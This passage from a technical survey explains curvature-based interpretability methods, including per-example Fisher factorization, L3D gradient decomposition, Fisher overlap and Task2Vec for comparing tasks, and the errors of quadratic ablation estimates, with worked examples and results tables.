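| Second eigenvector of the average, (0.45, −0.89) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| h₁ = (1, 0) | 1 | 0.36 |
| h₂ = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 1 |
| At right angles to h₂, (0.8, −0.6) | 0.64 | 0 |
| At right angles to h₁, (0, 1) | 0 | 0.64 |

Each eigenvector affects both inputs equally, so the eigenvectors don't show which input depends on which direction. The separate matrices give h₁ and h₂ directly. The last two rows show that the direction an input responds to most is not the best one for disturbing that input alone. Moving along h₁, the direction A responds to most, also disturbs B, while moving at right angles to h₂ disturbs only A.

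Real inputs probably use several directions at once. Suppose input C has the matrix F_C = h₁h₁ᵀ + h₂h₂ᵀ and input D has F_D = 3h₁h₁ᵀ + h₂h₂ᵀ. Either matrix alone can be split into two rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. Together they determine both directions, because the only linear combinations of them with rank one are multiples of F_D − F_C = 2h₁h₁ᵀ or of 3F_C − F_D = 2h₂h₂ᵀ.

This works because C and D use the directions in different proportions. If D used three times as much of both, it would add no information. *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) explains that diagonalizing several matrices together has a unique answer under a much weaker condition than diagonalizing one. However, *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) notes that the straightforward algorithm is not very robust to small errors in the matrices. Curvature matrices from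 a real network won't fit a short list of shared directions exactly, so practical methods look for an approximate fit.

### Factoring Fisher matrices

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *NPEFF*, introduced *non-negative per-example Fisher factorization*. They assume that a network has a fixed set of learned sub-computations, that each input uses only a few of them, and that each sub-computation involves much the same weights whenever it runs. The Fisher matrix of input i should then be roughly

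Fᵢ ≈ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, with every Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0

Each component hⱼ is a vector over all the weights, so it can span several layers. The coefficient Wᵢⱼ is the amount of component j in input i. Since no coefficient can be negative, one component cannot cancel curvature that another adds.

The fit minimizes the total squared difference between the two sides. Matena and Raffel first scale every Fisher matrix to the same size so that a few inputs with very large matrices don't dominate the components.

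```
for each input i:
    for each possible answer y, keep √p(y) × gradient of log p(y)
    scale these vectors so that F[i], the sum of their outer products, has size 1
W = random numbers between 0 and 1;  every h[j] = small random vector
update only the h's for 1,000 steps
repeat 3,000 times:
    for every input i and component j:
        N = h[j]ᵀ F[i] h[j]                       (actual curvature along h[j])
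        D = sum over k of W[i,k] (h[k]ᵀ h[j])²    (fitted curvature along h[j])
        W[i,j] = W[i,j] × N / D
    move every h[j] a small step that lowers the total error
```

If the fit has too little curvature along hⱼ, N/D is above one and the coefficient grows. Multiplying never makes a coefficient negative, but a coefficient that reaches zero stays there. Training only the h's at first keeps poor initial vectors from driving all the coefficients to zero.

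The algorithm needs only inner products between gradient vectors, so it never writes out a Fisher matrix. But storing a full gradient for every answer and input still takes too much memory. The original version kept only the largest entries of each gradient. The revised version, in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (2026), compresses the gradients with a random projection that roughly preserves inner products. To recover a weight direction from a compressed component, it searches for a vector that has few large entries and whose projection nearly matches the component. This step adds the assumption that each component involves relatively few weights.

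### What the components respond to

To interpret a component, one lists the inputs with the highest coefficients and looks for a pattern. In a model that judges whether two questions are duplicates, the top pairs for one component were questions about the same thing in different places, such as the best eye hospital in Kolkata and in Pune. One component of an image classifier had zebras as its top examples, followed by striped fish, lizards and molluscs.

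People easily see patterns in small samples, so the revised paper includes a blind test. Human judges and the language model Gemini 3 decided whether each group of five questions had a theme. Half the groups were top examples of a component, and half were questions chosen at random. For components from the language model GPT-2 Medium on a topic-labelling task, Gemini found a theme in 92% of the groups of top examples and none of the random ones, counting "maybe" as a yes. Matena and Raffel ran this test only on their own method, so it doesn't show that their components are easier to interpret than those from other methods.

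The theme shared by a component's top examples may not fully describe the component. When the language model SmolLM2-360M classified film reviews, the top examples for one component praised an actor or director, usually by name. Rewriting those reviews to be negative lowered the average coefficient from 0.192 to 0.014, and removing the names lowered it to 0.094, so both properties matter. But when Matena and Raffel wrote new reviews that praised actors and directors, some had a coefficient of exactly zero.

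They compared the method with clustering, which puts each input in one group according to its gradient, and with sparse autoencoders trained on activations. They counted components whose top examples all had the same predicted answer, and components whose top examples all had the same correct answer but not the same prediction. Components of the second kind could reflect minor influences that a stronger one outweighed.

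To test whether a component's direction matters for its top examples, they moved the weights along it and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. The disruption ratio in the table is the divergence on the top examples divided by that on random ones, averaged over components.

| GPT-2 Medium | Sentiment: same prediction | Sentiment: same correct answer only | Sentiment: disruption ratio | Topics: same prediction | Topics: same correct answer only | Topics: disruption ratio |
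|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher factorization | 67.0% | 16.0% | 37.0 | 16.9% | 4.3% | 34.4 |
| The same, using only the predicted answer's gradient | 67.0% | 16.0% | 37.0 | 95.1% | 0.2% | 30.6 |
| Gradient clustering | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.8 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 9.7 |
| Singular vectors of the gradients | 19.9% | 1.4% | 14.7 | 1.9% | 0.0% | 5.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 26.0% | 3.9% | – | 5.1% | 2.5% | – |

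The first two rows agree on sentiment because there are only two possible answers, whose gradients lie along one line. The scaled Fisher matrix therefore contains no more information than a single gradient. With ten topics, the full Fisher matrix reveals influences on answers the model did not choose, while the version that takes less compute mostly finds the reasons for the answer it did choose. The percentages don't measure interpretability, since an autoencoder feature can have a clear meaning unrelated to any answer.

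### Disturbing one component

For any small weight change δ, the factorization predicts a KL divergence on input i of about ½αᵢΣⱼWᵢⱼ(hⱼᵀδ)², where αᵢ is the size of the Fisher matrix before scaling. To disturb component j alone, δ should have a large inner product with hⱼ and small ones with the other components. The 2023 version starts with hⱼ and removes its parts along only those components whose cosine with hⱼ is below 0.35 in absolute value. In the two-input example the cosine is 0.6, so the method would move the weights along h₁ itself and disturb B 36% as much as A.

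On GPT-2 Medium, the disruption is specific to the direction, because the top examples are not more sensitive to weight changes in general. Their Fisher matrices were slightly smaller than those of random inputs, with ratios of 0.93 for sentiment and 0.87 for topics. Earlier tests gave smaller disruption ratios. The median was 7.64 for a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. For an image classifier, it was 4.81 with diagonal Fisher matrices and 2.45 with the low-rank form described here. The 2023 tests tried both signs of each step and reported the higher ratio.

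High ratios are partly to be expected, because the method chooses the top examples by how much of their curvature a component explains, and curvature determines the effect of a small step. The experiment mainly confirms that the factorization fits and that the quadratic approximation holds at that distance. It gives weaker evidence that the top examples share a mechanism. It also adds a direction to the weights instead of removing one.

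In the only test against a known answer, Matena and Raffel used a transformer compiled from a hand-written program, so they knew which concepts it used. For 30 of 32 components, the top 128 examples all shared at least one of those concepts. When they used 128 components, this was true of 92. They also tried to repair a model by disturbing 48 components associated with its mistakes. Only four of these changes improved accuracy by at least 0.5%, so disturbing a direction associated with errors does not necessarily correct them.

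### Factoring gradients between outputs

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, factor gradients instead of Fisher matrices. For each input, they take the gradient g of the divergence between the network's output and a *reference output*, which is the network's output on another randomly chosen input. They use a different input because comparing an output with itself would give a gradient of zero. The gradient g shows how to change the weights to bring the output closer to the reference or push it further away.

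The method, called L3D, learns two matrices so that

g ≈ V_out · top(V_in g)

V_in gives each weight direction a score for this gradient, "top" sets all but the largest scores to zero, and V_out sums the remaining directions, weighted by their scores. In every experiment, L3D kept the largest 10% of scores across a batch. Training minimizes the length of the error divided by the length of g.

The directions don't have to be orthogonal, because V_in and V_out are separate matrices. In the two-input example, V_out would have h₁ and h₂ as its columns, and V_in would be [[1, −0.75], [0, 1.25]]. Multiplying by V_in gives h₁ the scores (1, 0) and h₂ the scores (0, 1).

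L3D uses only first derivatives but is closely related to curvature. For the divergence ½‖f(x) − y_r‖², where y_r is the reference output, the gradient is Jᵀ(f(x) − y_r). The outer product of this gradient with itself, averaged over references, is JᵀKJ, where K is the average of (f(x) − y_r)(f(x) − y_r)ᵀ. This is a Gauss-Newton matrix for a single input, of the same form as those in *Complete-SVD*. It gives most weight to changes that would make the output resemble the outputs on other inputs. The gradient of the KL divergence is also Jᵀ times a vector, so with either divergence, a direction that leaves the output unchanged to first order has zero slope for every reference.

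### Toy networks and growing distances

Chrisman and colleagues first tested L3D on small networks built to do several separate jobs.

| Toy network | Directions learned | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies 5 inputs through 2 hidden units | 5 | 19% | One direction per input |
| Computes fixed combinations of 10 inputs through 5 hidden units | 10 | 6.4% | One direction per input |
| Handles 30 inputs that switch on in groups of 5 | 8 | Not stated | One direction per group and two unused |
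| Squares 5 inputs, using 4 hidden layers | 5 | 32% | One direction per input |

The second network is the best test of non-orthogonal directions because its jobs share weights. Chrisman and colleagues used the learned directions to estimate how strongly each input affects each output. Their estimates matched the true coefficients up to a change of scale, with r² = 0.92.

They attribute much of the 32% error to the 10% setting, which allowed an average of only half a direction per example. The same limit applied to the first network, where the error was 19%, so the limit is probably not the whole explanation. Allowing more directions did reduce the error for the squaring network.

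Next, they moved the weights further and further along each direction. In the copying network, a large enough step completely switched off the copying of one input. It also had small side effects on inputs whose representations overlapped with that input's, as expected from moving along h₁ in the two-input example. In the squaring network, moving along one direction mainly changed the matching output. Larger steps also changed other outputs, but much less. Moving along two directions at once produced little interference.

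This is encouraging, because a gradient only describes the region close to the trained weights. But local information may be unusually reliable in these networks, because they perform independent tasks on inputs that are rarely active together. Chrisman and colleagues suspect that the method depends on large networks having many degenerate directions, and that it could fail for networks that pack computations more tightly.

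### Trials on trained models

They also decomposed one attention block of an 8-million-weight language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. With 100 directions, the missing part of the gradient was 40% as long as the gradient itself. One direction mostly affected predictions after "Thank", where the next word is "you". Another affected predictions after phrases such as "shook his" and "look at each", which are usually followed by "head" and "other".

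Chrisman and colleagues call the ten directions in their main text "cherry-picked", though they also list all the others and consider most of them interpretable. They did not run a blind test or compare the directions with random ones. A comparison with random directions would be especially useful because random directions did well in POLCA's arithmetic test.

In one block of the small vision network MobileNet-v3, the gradient reconstruction error was lower, at 23%, but many directions were harder to interpret and 40% of them were never used. Directions that reconstruct the gradients well can therefore still be hard to interpret.

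### How many components, and of what kind

Both methods require choosing the number of components in advance. When Matena and Raffel increased this number, broad components split into narrower ones. For example, a component for contradictory words split into one for colours and another for "cat" and "dog". Either level of detail may be useful, and the factorization provides no criterion for choosing between them.

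Results also vary with the random start. On film reviews, matching components from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with 32 components and 0.85 with 512. Their coefficients agreed less, at 0.83 and 0.61. This matters because researchers interpret components by looking at the inputs with the highest coefficients.

L3D also requires choosing a rank for each direction within a weight matrix. In the toy network with groups of five inputs, the directions should have had rank five, but rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients almost as well, so low error is not enough to determine the true rank. L3D also needs a reference output. Chrisman and colleagues considered a uniform output and the average output before choosing random ones, but did not compare the three rigorously. A direction that supports every output might matter to all inputs without helping to turn one output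 into another, and they do not settle whether a decomposition should include it.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions, and that the weights alone don't determine which one corresponds to the mechanisms the model uses. Its method narrows the choice by tying each component to a feature of the activations. Per-example curvature instead narrows it by requiring the same directions to explain many inputs.

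### Reaching larger models

Computing the Fisher matrix for one trivia question took about 2.3 seconds on a language model with 360 million weights, compared with 0.014 seconds to compute the activations. At that rate, 40,000 questions take about 26 hours on one GPU, before any factoring. Many GPUs can share the work. Matena and Raffel also applied the method to a model with 1.7 billion weights. L3D has so far decomposed only single blocks of small models.

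*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) applies the decomposition to a larger model, Gemma-3 4B, by limiting it to 2.2 million adapter weights added during fine-tuning. The method computes one gradient for each of 5,000 training documents and rotates it into an EK-FAC eigenbasis. It divides each entry by the square root of its curvature so that high-curvature directions don't dominate, then expresses each gradient as a combination of a few "atoms" from a set of 500.

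For 43 of the 500 atoms, the gradients of the top documents had an average cosine similarity above 0.1. Rosser considers most of the others noise or overly broad mixtures. The useful ones corresponded to kinds of task, such as arithmetic or grammar correction, rather than subjects. Moving the weights along one atom with a score of only 0.103 raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, so this score is a poor guide to how strongly an atom can steer the model. Rosser did not test random directions of the same length for comparison.

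The rotation keeps only the 50 leading eigenvectors in each part of the adapter. Because the eigenvectors come from curvature averaged over all documents, this step can discard the rarely used directions that splitting by example is supposed to preserve. Fisher factorization can also miss rare directions, since a component used by one input in 1,000 does little to reduce the total error. Matena and Raffel address this by freezing the general components and fitting additional ones to a chosen set of inputs, but this requires knowing which inputs to choose.

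Information about which inputs use a component may matter more than curvature. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner took rank-one weight components that other methods had found in 20 small networks and tried to group them into known mechanisms. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, grouping components by whether the networks needed them on the same inputs scored 0.99, grouping by K-FAC similarity scored 0.25, and grouping by a Fisher similarity based on output gradients scored −0.01. The same Fisher similarity scored 0.36 on constructed examples where shared use gave no signal. Mayner tested a way of grouping components, not Matena and Raffel's factorization, which records how much each input uses each component.

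The directions from L3D also have no natural sign or size. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, L3D reconstructs gradients, whereas decompositions trained by ablation reconstruct the weights. The L3D directions therefore need not sum to the network's weights, and finding one does not determine how much of the weights to remove to switch it off.

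## Measuring which weights different tasks share

Some methods split curvature by example to find weight directions that several inputs share. A simpler approach is to average the curvature over each task's examples and compare the averages. If performance on two tasks is sensitive to the same weights, the network may handle both tasks in the same way. This comparison is useful for changing one ability without disturbing another, or for choosing a trained model to adapt to a new task.

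### Fisher overlap

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who introduced elastic weight consolidation, also proposed a measure of how far two tasks' Fisher matrices overlap. It first scales both matrices, F₁ and F₂, so that their diagonal entries add up to 1. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, give the distance between them as

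d² = ½ tr(F₁ + F₂ − 2(F₁F₂)^½)

and the *Fisher overlap* is 1 − d². It is 1 if one matrix is a multiple of the other and 0 if the tasks depend on entirely separate weights. (Wi and Park also write d² as half the length of F₁^½ − F₂^½. The length should be squared, and even then the two formulas agree only for some matrices, including diagonal ones.)

If we keep only the diagonals, f₁ and f₂, the overlap becomes Σ√(f₁ᵢf₂ᵢ). This is the cosine similarity between the elementwise square roots of f₁ and f₂. Ordinary cosine similarity uses f₁ and f₂ directly, so the largest Fisher values count for more.

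| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Task B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Square root of the product | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The bottom row adds up to a Fisher overlap of 0.73, while the cosine similarity is only 0.33. The two tasks rank the weights in opposite orders, so no rearrangement of task B's values would lower either score, even though an overlap of 0.73 sounds high.

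Kirkpatrick and colleagues computed the overlap in each layer for their shuffled-digit tasks. When two tasks differed only in how a small square of pixels was shuffled, the overlap was high throughout the network. When nearly the whole image was shuffled, the early layers overlapped much less, but the layers near the output still overlapped. This makes sense because the two tasks had different inputs but the same ten digit labels.

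### Task2Vec

Fisher values from two different networks can't be compared weight by weight. *TASK2VEC* (Achille, Maji and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using one fixed network, the *probe network*, for every task. It describes an image-classification task by one number per filter, where a filter is a group of weights that detects one pattern anywhere in an image.

```
probe = image classifier trained on ImageNet, with its weights frozen
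for each task:
    train a new final layer on top of the probe
    draw labels from the resulting predictions
    F = average squared gradient for each weight in the probe
    f[task] = average of F within each filter
for each pair of tasks a and b, filter by filter:
    p = f[a] / (f[a] + f[b])
    q = f[b] / (f[a] + f[b])
distance = 1 − cosine similarity between p and q
```

Dividing by the sum makes filters with very different Fisher values count equally. In the three-weight example, p is (0.875, 0.5, 0.125) and q is the same list reversed, so the similarity is 0.45 and the distance is 0.55. But a filter that neither task depends on also counts as much as one essential to both.

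Direct Fisher estimates were too noisy for tasks with few images, so Achille and colleagues instead added random noise to the weights and learned how much noise each filter could tolerate. Filters that tolerate little noise get high values. If a task has too few examples to learn anything, every filter gets the same default value, and they call the resulting set of values the trivial embedding.

"Task2Vec: Task Embedding for Meta-Learning" used Fisher values to compute embeddings for 1,460 tasks, such as identifying species of rodents or recognizing attributes of clothes. Bird tasks from two different datasets had similar embeddings, as did the tasks of recognizing jeans, denim and ripped clothing. A comparison based only on average activations grouped all the clothing tasks together because they used the same kind of photographs. Fisher values can separate such tasks because the values depend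 on what the final layer has learned to predict.

In a practical test, Achille and colleagues picked a network for each new task from those already trained on other tasks. They trained a classifier on its features and compared the error with that of the best available choice. One set of 50 tasks covered only animals and plants, and the other mixed all the datasets.

| How the network was chosen | Animals and plants | Mixed tasks |
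|---|---|---|
| Best choice, found by trying them all | 31.2% error | 22.9% error |
| At random | 60% more errors | 112% more |
| Always the general ImageNet network | 30% more | 76% more |
| Trained on the nearest task | 43% more | 40% more |
| Nearest task, with a bonus for complex tasks | 10% more | 29% more |
| Distance learned from past results | 7% more | 28% more |

On animal and plant tasks, choosing the network trained on the nearest task worked worse than always using the ImageNet network. The nearest tasks were often too simple for a network to learn useful features from them. The bonus corrects for this by subtracting 0.15 times a task's distance from the trivial embedding, which makes networks trained on complex tasks count as closer. Similarity in Fisher values was therefore useful for choosing a network only when combined with a measure of the other task's complexity.

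The results also depend on the probe. When the probe was VGG-13, an older architecture, the 10% in the table rose to 38%. An embedding describes how a task would use one particular network's features, and a network trained on the task from scratch might develop quite different features.

### From images to text

In 2020, Tu Vu and colleagues adapted Task2Vec to language tasks to predict which dataset a model should train on first to do better on another one. Li and colleagues repeated the test with the language model BERT and 22 datasets, and also tried replacing the Fisher values with the record of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer keeps. They fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT on each dataset, so the copies started with the same weights but had different ones when they were compared.

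The table shows the average rank each method gave to the dataset that really was the best starting point, so lower is better. The last column is the rank expected from guessing.

| Target tasks and number of candidates | Fisher | Adam's record | Largest dataset first | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and regression, 10 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Classification and regression, 21 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
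| Question answering, 10 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Question answering, 21 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 10.8 | 11.0 |

Adam's record did best in every row. The Fisher did better with 21 candidates on a different score, which rewards putting the best dataset at or near the top. Both methods beat dataset size, as Li and colleagues emphasize, but dataset size is a weak baseline that did at most slightly better than guessing. Even the Fisher barely beat guessing in the third row. Many of the datasets were about equally helpful, which makes any ranking noisy.

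Sileo and Moens (2021), in *Analysis and Prediction of NLP models via Task Embeddings*, trained a model on 101 language tasks together, giving it a short description of each task. Average accuracy was 67.5% with descriptions based on Fisher information, 69.9% with descriptions made by averaging representations of each task's text, and 79.7% with descriptions learned during training. These results are only indirect evidence about weights, because the Fisher values measured sensitivity to one of the model's activations.

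The same distances can measure how varied a collection of text is. *Beyond Scale* (Miranda, Lee and colleagues, 2023) treats each batch of text as a task. The researchers retrain the last layer of GPT-2 on each batch, compute the Fisher diagonal with tokens sampled from the model, and take the cosine distance between the diagonals of different batches. They call the average distance the *diversity coefficient*.

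| Text | Diversity coefficient |
|---|---|
| One token repeated almost throughout | 0.05 |
| US patents | 0.16 |
| Medical abstracts | 0.17 |
| WikiText-103, from Wikipedia | 0.21 |
| C4, a collection of web pages | 0.24 |
| The Pile, a broad mixture of sources | 0.25 |
| Random tokens | 0.40 |

The order is sensible, though random tokens get the highest score, so high diversity alone does not make text good for training. The score also depends on how the text is divided into batches. A combination of five sources scored 0.22 when each batch mixed the sources and 0.29 when each batch came from a single source.

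Miranda and colleagues trained models from scratch on patents, on medical abstracts and on both, and tested them on web text. In all 15 comparisons shown, loss was lower when the training text was more diverse. They report that a straight line explains about 80% of the variation on average, but each line was fitted to only three points, and a line fitted to three random points would explain about 50%. All the comparisons use the same three datasets, so they can't show whether diversity or some other difference lowered the loss. For example, medical abstracts are more like web text than patents are.

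### Shared weights in language models

Wi and Park computed the Fisher overlap between the text that the language model RoBERTa was pretrained on and the tasks in GLUE, a standard set of language tests. They split the weight matrices into singular components, grouped these by size, and rebuilt partial weights from each group. On every task, the overlap fell steadily from the largest components to the smallest. They conclude that fine-tuning can reuse the large components, while the small ones need more adapting.

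That may be right, but a network rebuilt from one group of components differs from the network people use. Without the large components it may hardly work, and its Fisher values would then reflect how a broken network responds to changes. Computing the Fisher information on the intact network and then comparing the tasks along each singular component would avoid this.

In *Less is MoE*, He, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared eight benchmarks in Qwen1.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts language model that passes each token through only a few of its many blocks, called experts. For each benchmark, they scored the experts' 1.35 million hidden units by the empirical Fisher and kept the highest-scoring half. Any two benchmarks shared between 53.6% and 69.6% of the units kept for each.

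Two random halves would share 50%, so the lower figure is barely above chance. The pairs that shared the most look related. The two tests in Chinese shared 69.6%, the two programming tests 66.5%, and the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH 65.3%.

Selection by Fisher score kept 4.88% of the units for all eight benchmarks and discarded another 4.01% for all eight. If the choices were independent, each figure would be about 0.4%. The scores also distinguished units by their importance to accuracy. Removing the units kept for every benchmark reduced accuracy to almost zero on all of them. Removing the units kept for none did little harm on most benchmarks, though MATH accuracy fell from 13.0% to 8.7%.

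It is less clear that the shared units hold a shared skill. He and colleagues also switched off the 12 units with the highest scores on GSM8K.

| | GSM8K | MATH | Programming | General reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 35.9% | 13.0% | 28.6% | 30.7% | 59.8% |
| Without the 12 units | 0.8% | 1.1% | 10.7% | 23.6% | 56.7% |

They suggest that MATH suffers because it shares more units with GSM8K than the knowledge tests do. But an overlap among hundreds of thousands of units is weak evidence about 12 of them, and they also offer a better explanation. Removing the 12 units reduces attention to the first token by about 70% in the middle layers, and many models rely on that attention to keep long outputs stable. The damaged model often repeats the question instead of answering it. The knowledge tests are multiple-choice and need only one token, so their scores would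 hold up under this kind of damage whatever their subject. The 12 units may have more to do with writing long answers than with mathematics.

Wang, Zhang and Zheng (2025), in *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models*, found almost no correlation between forgetting and how much the weights changed for different tasks overlapped. If sharing weights caused interference, tasks that share more of them should disrupt each other more. They trained Llama3-8B on eight tasks in turn, changing only the 0.1% of weights with the highest scores for each task. One version scored weights by the empirical Fisher. The other divided the size of the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, which favours weights that most examples would push the same way. The correlation was 0.01 for the first version and −0.04 for the second.

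This shows no relationship, but the test could easily have missed one, because the overlaps were all fairly low and eight tasks make only 28 distinct pairs. We should also expect any link to be weak, because the estimated harm to task A, ½ΣFᵢδᵢ², depends on how far training on B moves each weight (δᵢ) as well as on A's Fisher values (Fᵢ). Training on B can harm A by moving weights outside A's top 0.1%, and moving a shared weight only slightly does little harm. A better predictor would use the Fisher values and the weight changes directly.

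### Why similar scores can mislead

Two tasks can be sensitive to the same weight but have their lowest losses at opposite values of it. Suppose task A has the loss (w − 1)² and task B has the loss (w + 1)². Their curvatures are equal everywhere, so the overlap is 1, but A's loss is lowest at w = 1 and B's at w = −1. Fisher values don't show which way training on a task would move a weight, because they average squared gradients and squaring removes the sign.

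The diagonal also doesn't show whether tasks use the same combination of weights. Suppose task A depends only on the sum of two weights. If task B also depends only on their sum, the tasks share their one important direction. If B depends only on their difference, the tasks share no important direction, since changing the sum alone affects A but not B. In both cases, each task's scaled diagonal is (0.5, 0.5), so the diagonal overlap is 1. The overlap between the full matrices is correctly 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The diagonal overlap is never lower than the full overlap, so leaving out interactions between weights can make tasks look more alike but never less.

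K-FAC's Kronecker product of an output-gradient matrix G and an input matrix A is a practical way to include many of these interactions. The square root and trace in the overlap formula both split across a Kronecker product, so the layer's overlap is the overlap between the two tasks' G matrices times the overlap between their A matrices. Computing it requires only these small matrices. The two factors also separate similarity in the inputs the tasks feed the layer from similarity in the outputs they depend on. If the A matrices overlap by 0.9 and the G matrices by 0.3, the tasks feed the layer similar inputs but depend on different outputs, and the total overlap is 0.27.

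Even an accurately measured overlap can reflect abilities that nearly every task needs. Any two tests written in English require the model to recognize words, follow grammar and produce readable text, so a high overlap between a history test and a law test may show only that both are in English. The 4.88% of units that He and colleagues kept for every benchmark probably include many that support these general abilities, since removing them ruined performance on every test.

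### Controls for overlap

An overlap score should be compared with the score expected by chance, which for Fisher overlap is far from zero. If the Fisher values of two unrelated tasks were independent draws from the same exponential distribution, their overlap over many weights would be about 0.79 and their cosine similarity 0.5. These chance levels depend on how unequal the values are, so it is best to measure them by shuffling one task's values among the weights of each layer and recomputing the score. The shuffling is done within layers because some layers have higher Fisher values than others on every task. In the three-weight example, the average over all shuffles is 0.85, so the actual score of 0.73 is below chance.

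The score also needs a ceiling, which one can estimate by measuring the overlap between two samples of examples from the same task. GSM8K and MATH share 65.3% of their units, against 50% by chance. If two samples of GSM8K questions shared 80%, the two benchmarks would be about halfway between unrelated tasks and the same task. If the samples shared only 66%, the method would barely distinguish GSM8K from MATH. He and colleagues used 128 examples per benchmark in their main experiments, which is few enough for differences between samples to matter.

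When task descriptions are learned by training, random starts can make comparisons between tasks even less reliable. Sileo and Moens learned three descriptions of each task, each from a different random start. A description's ten nearest neighbours included another description of the same task 62% of the time for grammar tasks and 30% of the time for tasks about whether statements are factual, compared with about 1% by chance.

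To account for weights used for language in general, one can also compute each task's overlap with ordinary text. If a history test overlaps with a law test no more than it does with random web pages, there is no evidence that the two subjects share weights beyond the general ones. Comparing tasks that have the same format but different subjects would also have helped to interpret the effect of the 12 units.

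Ablation gives the most direct evidence that two tasks share weights. One scores each weight by Fᵢwᵢ², as for any deletion, then removes the weights that score highly for both task A and task B and measures performance on A, B and ordinary text. One repeats this on fresh copies of the model, removing equally large sets of weights that score highly for only A, only B, or neither. If A and B share something specific, removing the joint set should reduce performance on both tasks much more than on ordinary text. Interpreting the results needs care, because Li and Subramani found that parts selected for one task can matter almost as much to another.

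### Finding weights specific to one task

Some recent studies search for task-specific weights by intervening on the model. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked whether a model uses the same weights for a fact across different tasks, such as answering an open question, answering a multiple-choice question or verifying a statement. For each fact and task, they trained a mask that selects a small set of attention heads and hidden neurons. The training rewarded masks for which removing the selected components made the model fail on that fact in that task without affecting other facts or tasks.

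They found such sets in all four models they studied. In OLMo-2-7B, on facts about countries' official languages, removing a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and form by 29% to 89% of the original value. Accuracy on the same fact in other forms, and on other facts in the same form, fell by at most 8%. A related model's behaviour during training also suggests some separation. In 48% of the cases they could test, the model already knew a fact in one form and could generally handle a second form, but failed on that fact in the second form.

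A Fisher comparison of the same question forms could still find a large overlap. The masks are trained to leave out shared components, meaning any that the model also needs for other forms or facts. Elhelo and colleagues show that part of what the model uses for a fact is specific to the form of the question, but the rest may well be shared. Fisher overlap has the opposite bias, because a large shared part can hide a small specific one.

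In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test what particular weights contribute by copying them between models. They copy the weights of one attention head or neuron from a model trained to follow instructions into the base model it was trained from. They then measure how much closer this brings the base model's activations to a direction associated with following instructions. If the copied weights close 20% of the gap between the two models, the component scores 0.2. The heads and neurons that score well are mostly in early layers, while heads in the middle layers gather their signals and pass them on.

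A component can therefore look important during a computation even if training stored little of the ability in its own weights. Fisher values don't distinguish such a component from one whose weights do store the ability, since a small change to either can affect the output. Sun and colleagues studied only one ability, but their method could test whether tasks share components if one trained two versions of a model on different tasks and checked whether copying the same components from each version restores performance on that version's task. Even if it does, the two tasks might need different values for the same weights, so one would also have to copy the weights trained on one task and test them on the other.

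## Checking curvature predictions against real ablations

Second derivatives describe the effect of moving the weights a very small distance, but an ablation deletes a whole weight or component. For a step δ of any size, the exact rise in a smooth loss is

ΔL = gᵀδ + ∫₀¹ (1 − s) δᵀH(θ + sδ)δ ds

where H(θ + sδ) is the Hessian a fraction s of the way along the step. The quadratic approximation uses the Hessian at the trained weights for the whole path. Its estimate is therefore too low if the curvature rises along the path and too high if the curvature falls.

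### A confident prediction

Suppose a classifier gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w is a single weight. The cross-entropy loss is L = log(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 8, the probability is 0.9997, the slope of the loss is −0.000335 and its curvature is 0.000335. Removing w is a step of −8, so the slope term contributes 0.0027 and the curvature term 0.0107, for a predicted rise of 0.013. Removing w actually lowers the probability to one half and raises the loss by 0.693, about 52 times the prediction. A pruning method that relied on this estimate would delete w before a weight whose removal is correctly predicted to raise the loss by 0.02.

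The prediction is *saturated*, meaning it is so close to certainty that small changes in w hardly affect it. The curvature grows from 0.000335 at w = 8 to 0.25 at w = 0.

Switching to a behavioural loss removes the slope term but does not correct the error from saturation. If the loss is the KL divergence from the original prediction, the predicted increase in loss from removing w is 0.0107, but the actual increase is 0.690.

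The quadratic approximation can also overestimate the effect of removing a weight. Suppose a second weight of −8 cancels w, so that the model gives each answer a probability of one half. The curvature of the KL divergence along w is now 0.25, so the predicted divergence from removing w is ½ × 0.25 × 8² = 8. The actual divergence is 3.3, because the curvature falls to 0.000335 as w goes to zero. The approximation ranks the two removals correctly, but it predicts that the second causes about 750 times as much divergence as the first, when the actual ratio is about five.

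Squared distance between logits would make the quadratic approximation exact in both cases, because the logit is linear in w. But a language model also has saturated internal parts, such as the softmax that sets its attention weights, and changing the output measure doesn't remove that saturation.

### Measured errors in trained networks

In trained networks, the curvature often falls with distance from a minimum, so the loss grows more slowly than a quadratic. Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, called this *subquadratic growth*. They trained three image classifiers by gradient descent until the loss had nearly stopped falling, then plotted the loss along the line of the gradient. The second differences of the loss, which are proportional to curvature when the spacing is small, got smaller with distance from the minimum in all three. The quadratic approximation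 held only within a very small region. Over longer distances, the plots showed a small, sharp well inside a much wider and flatter one.

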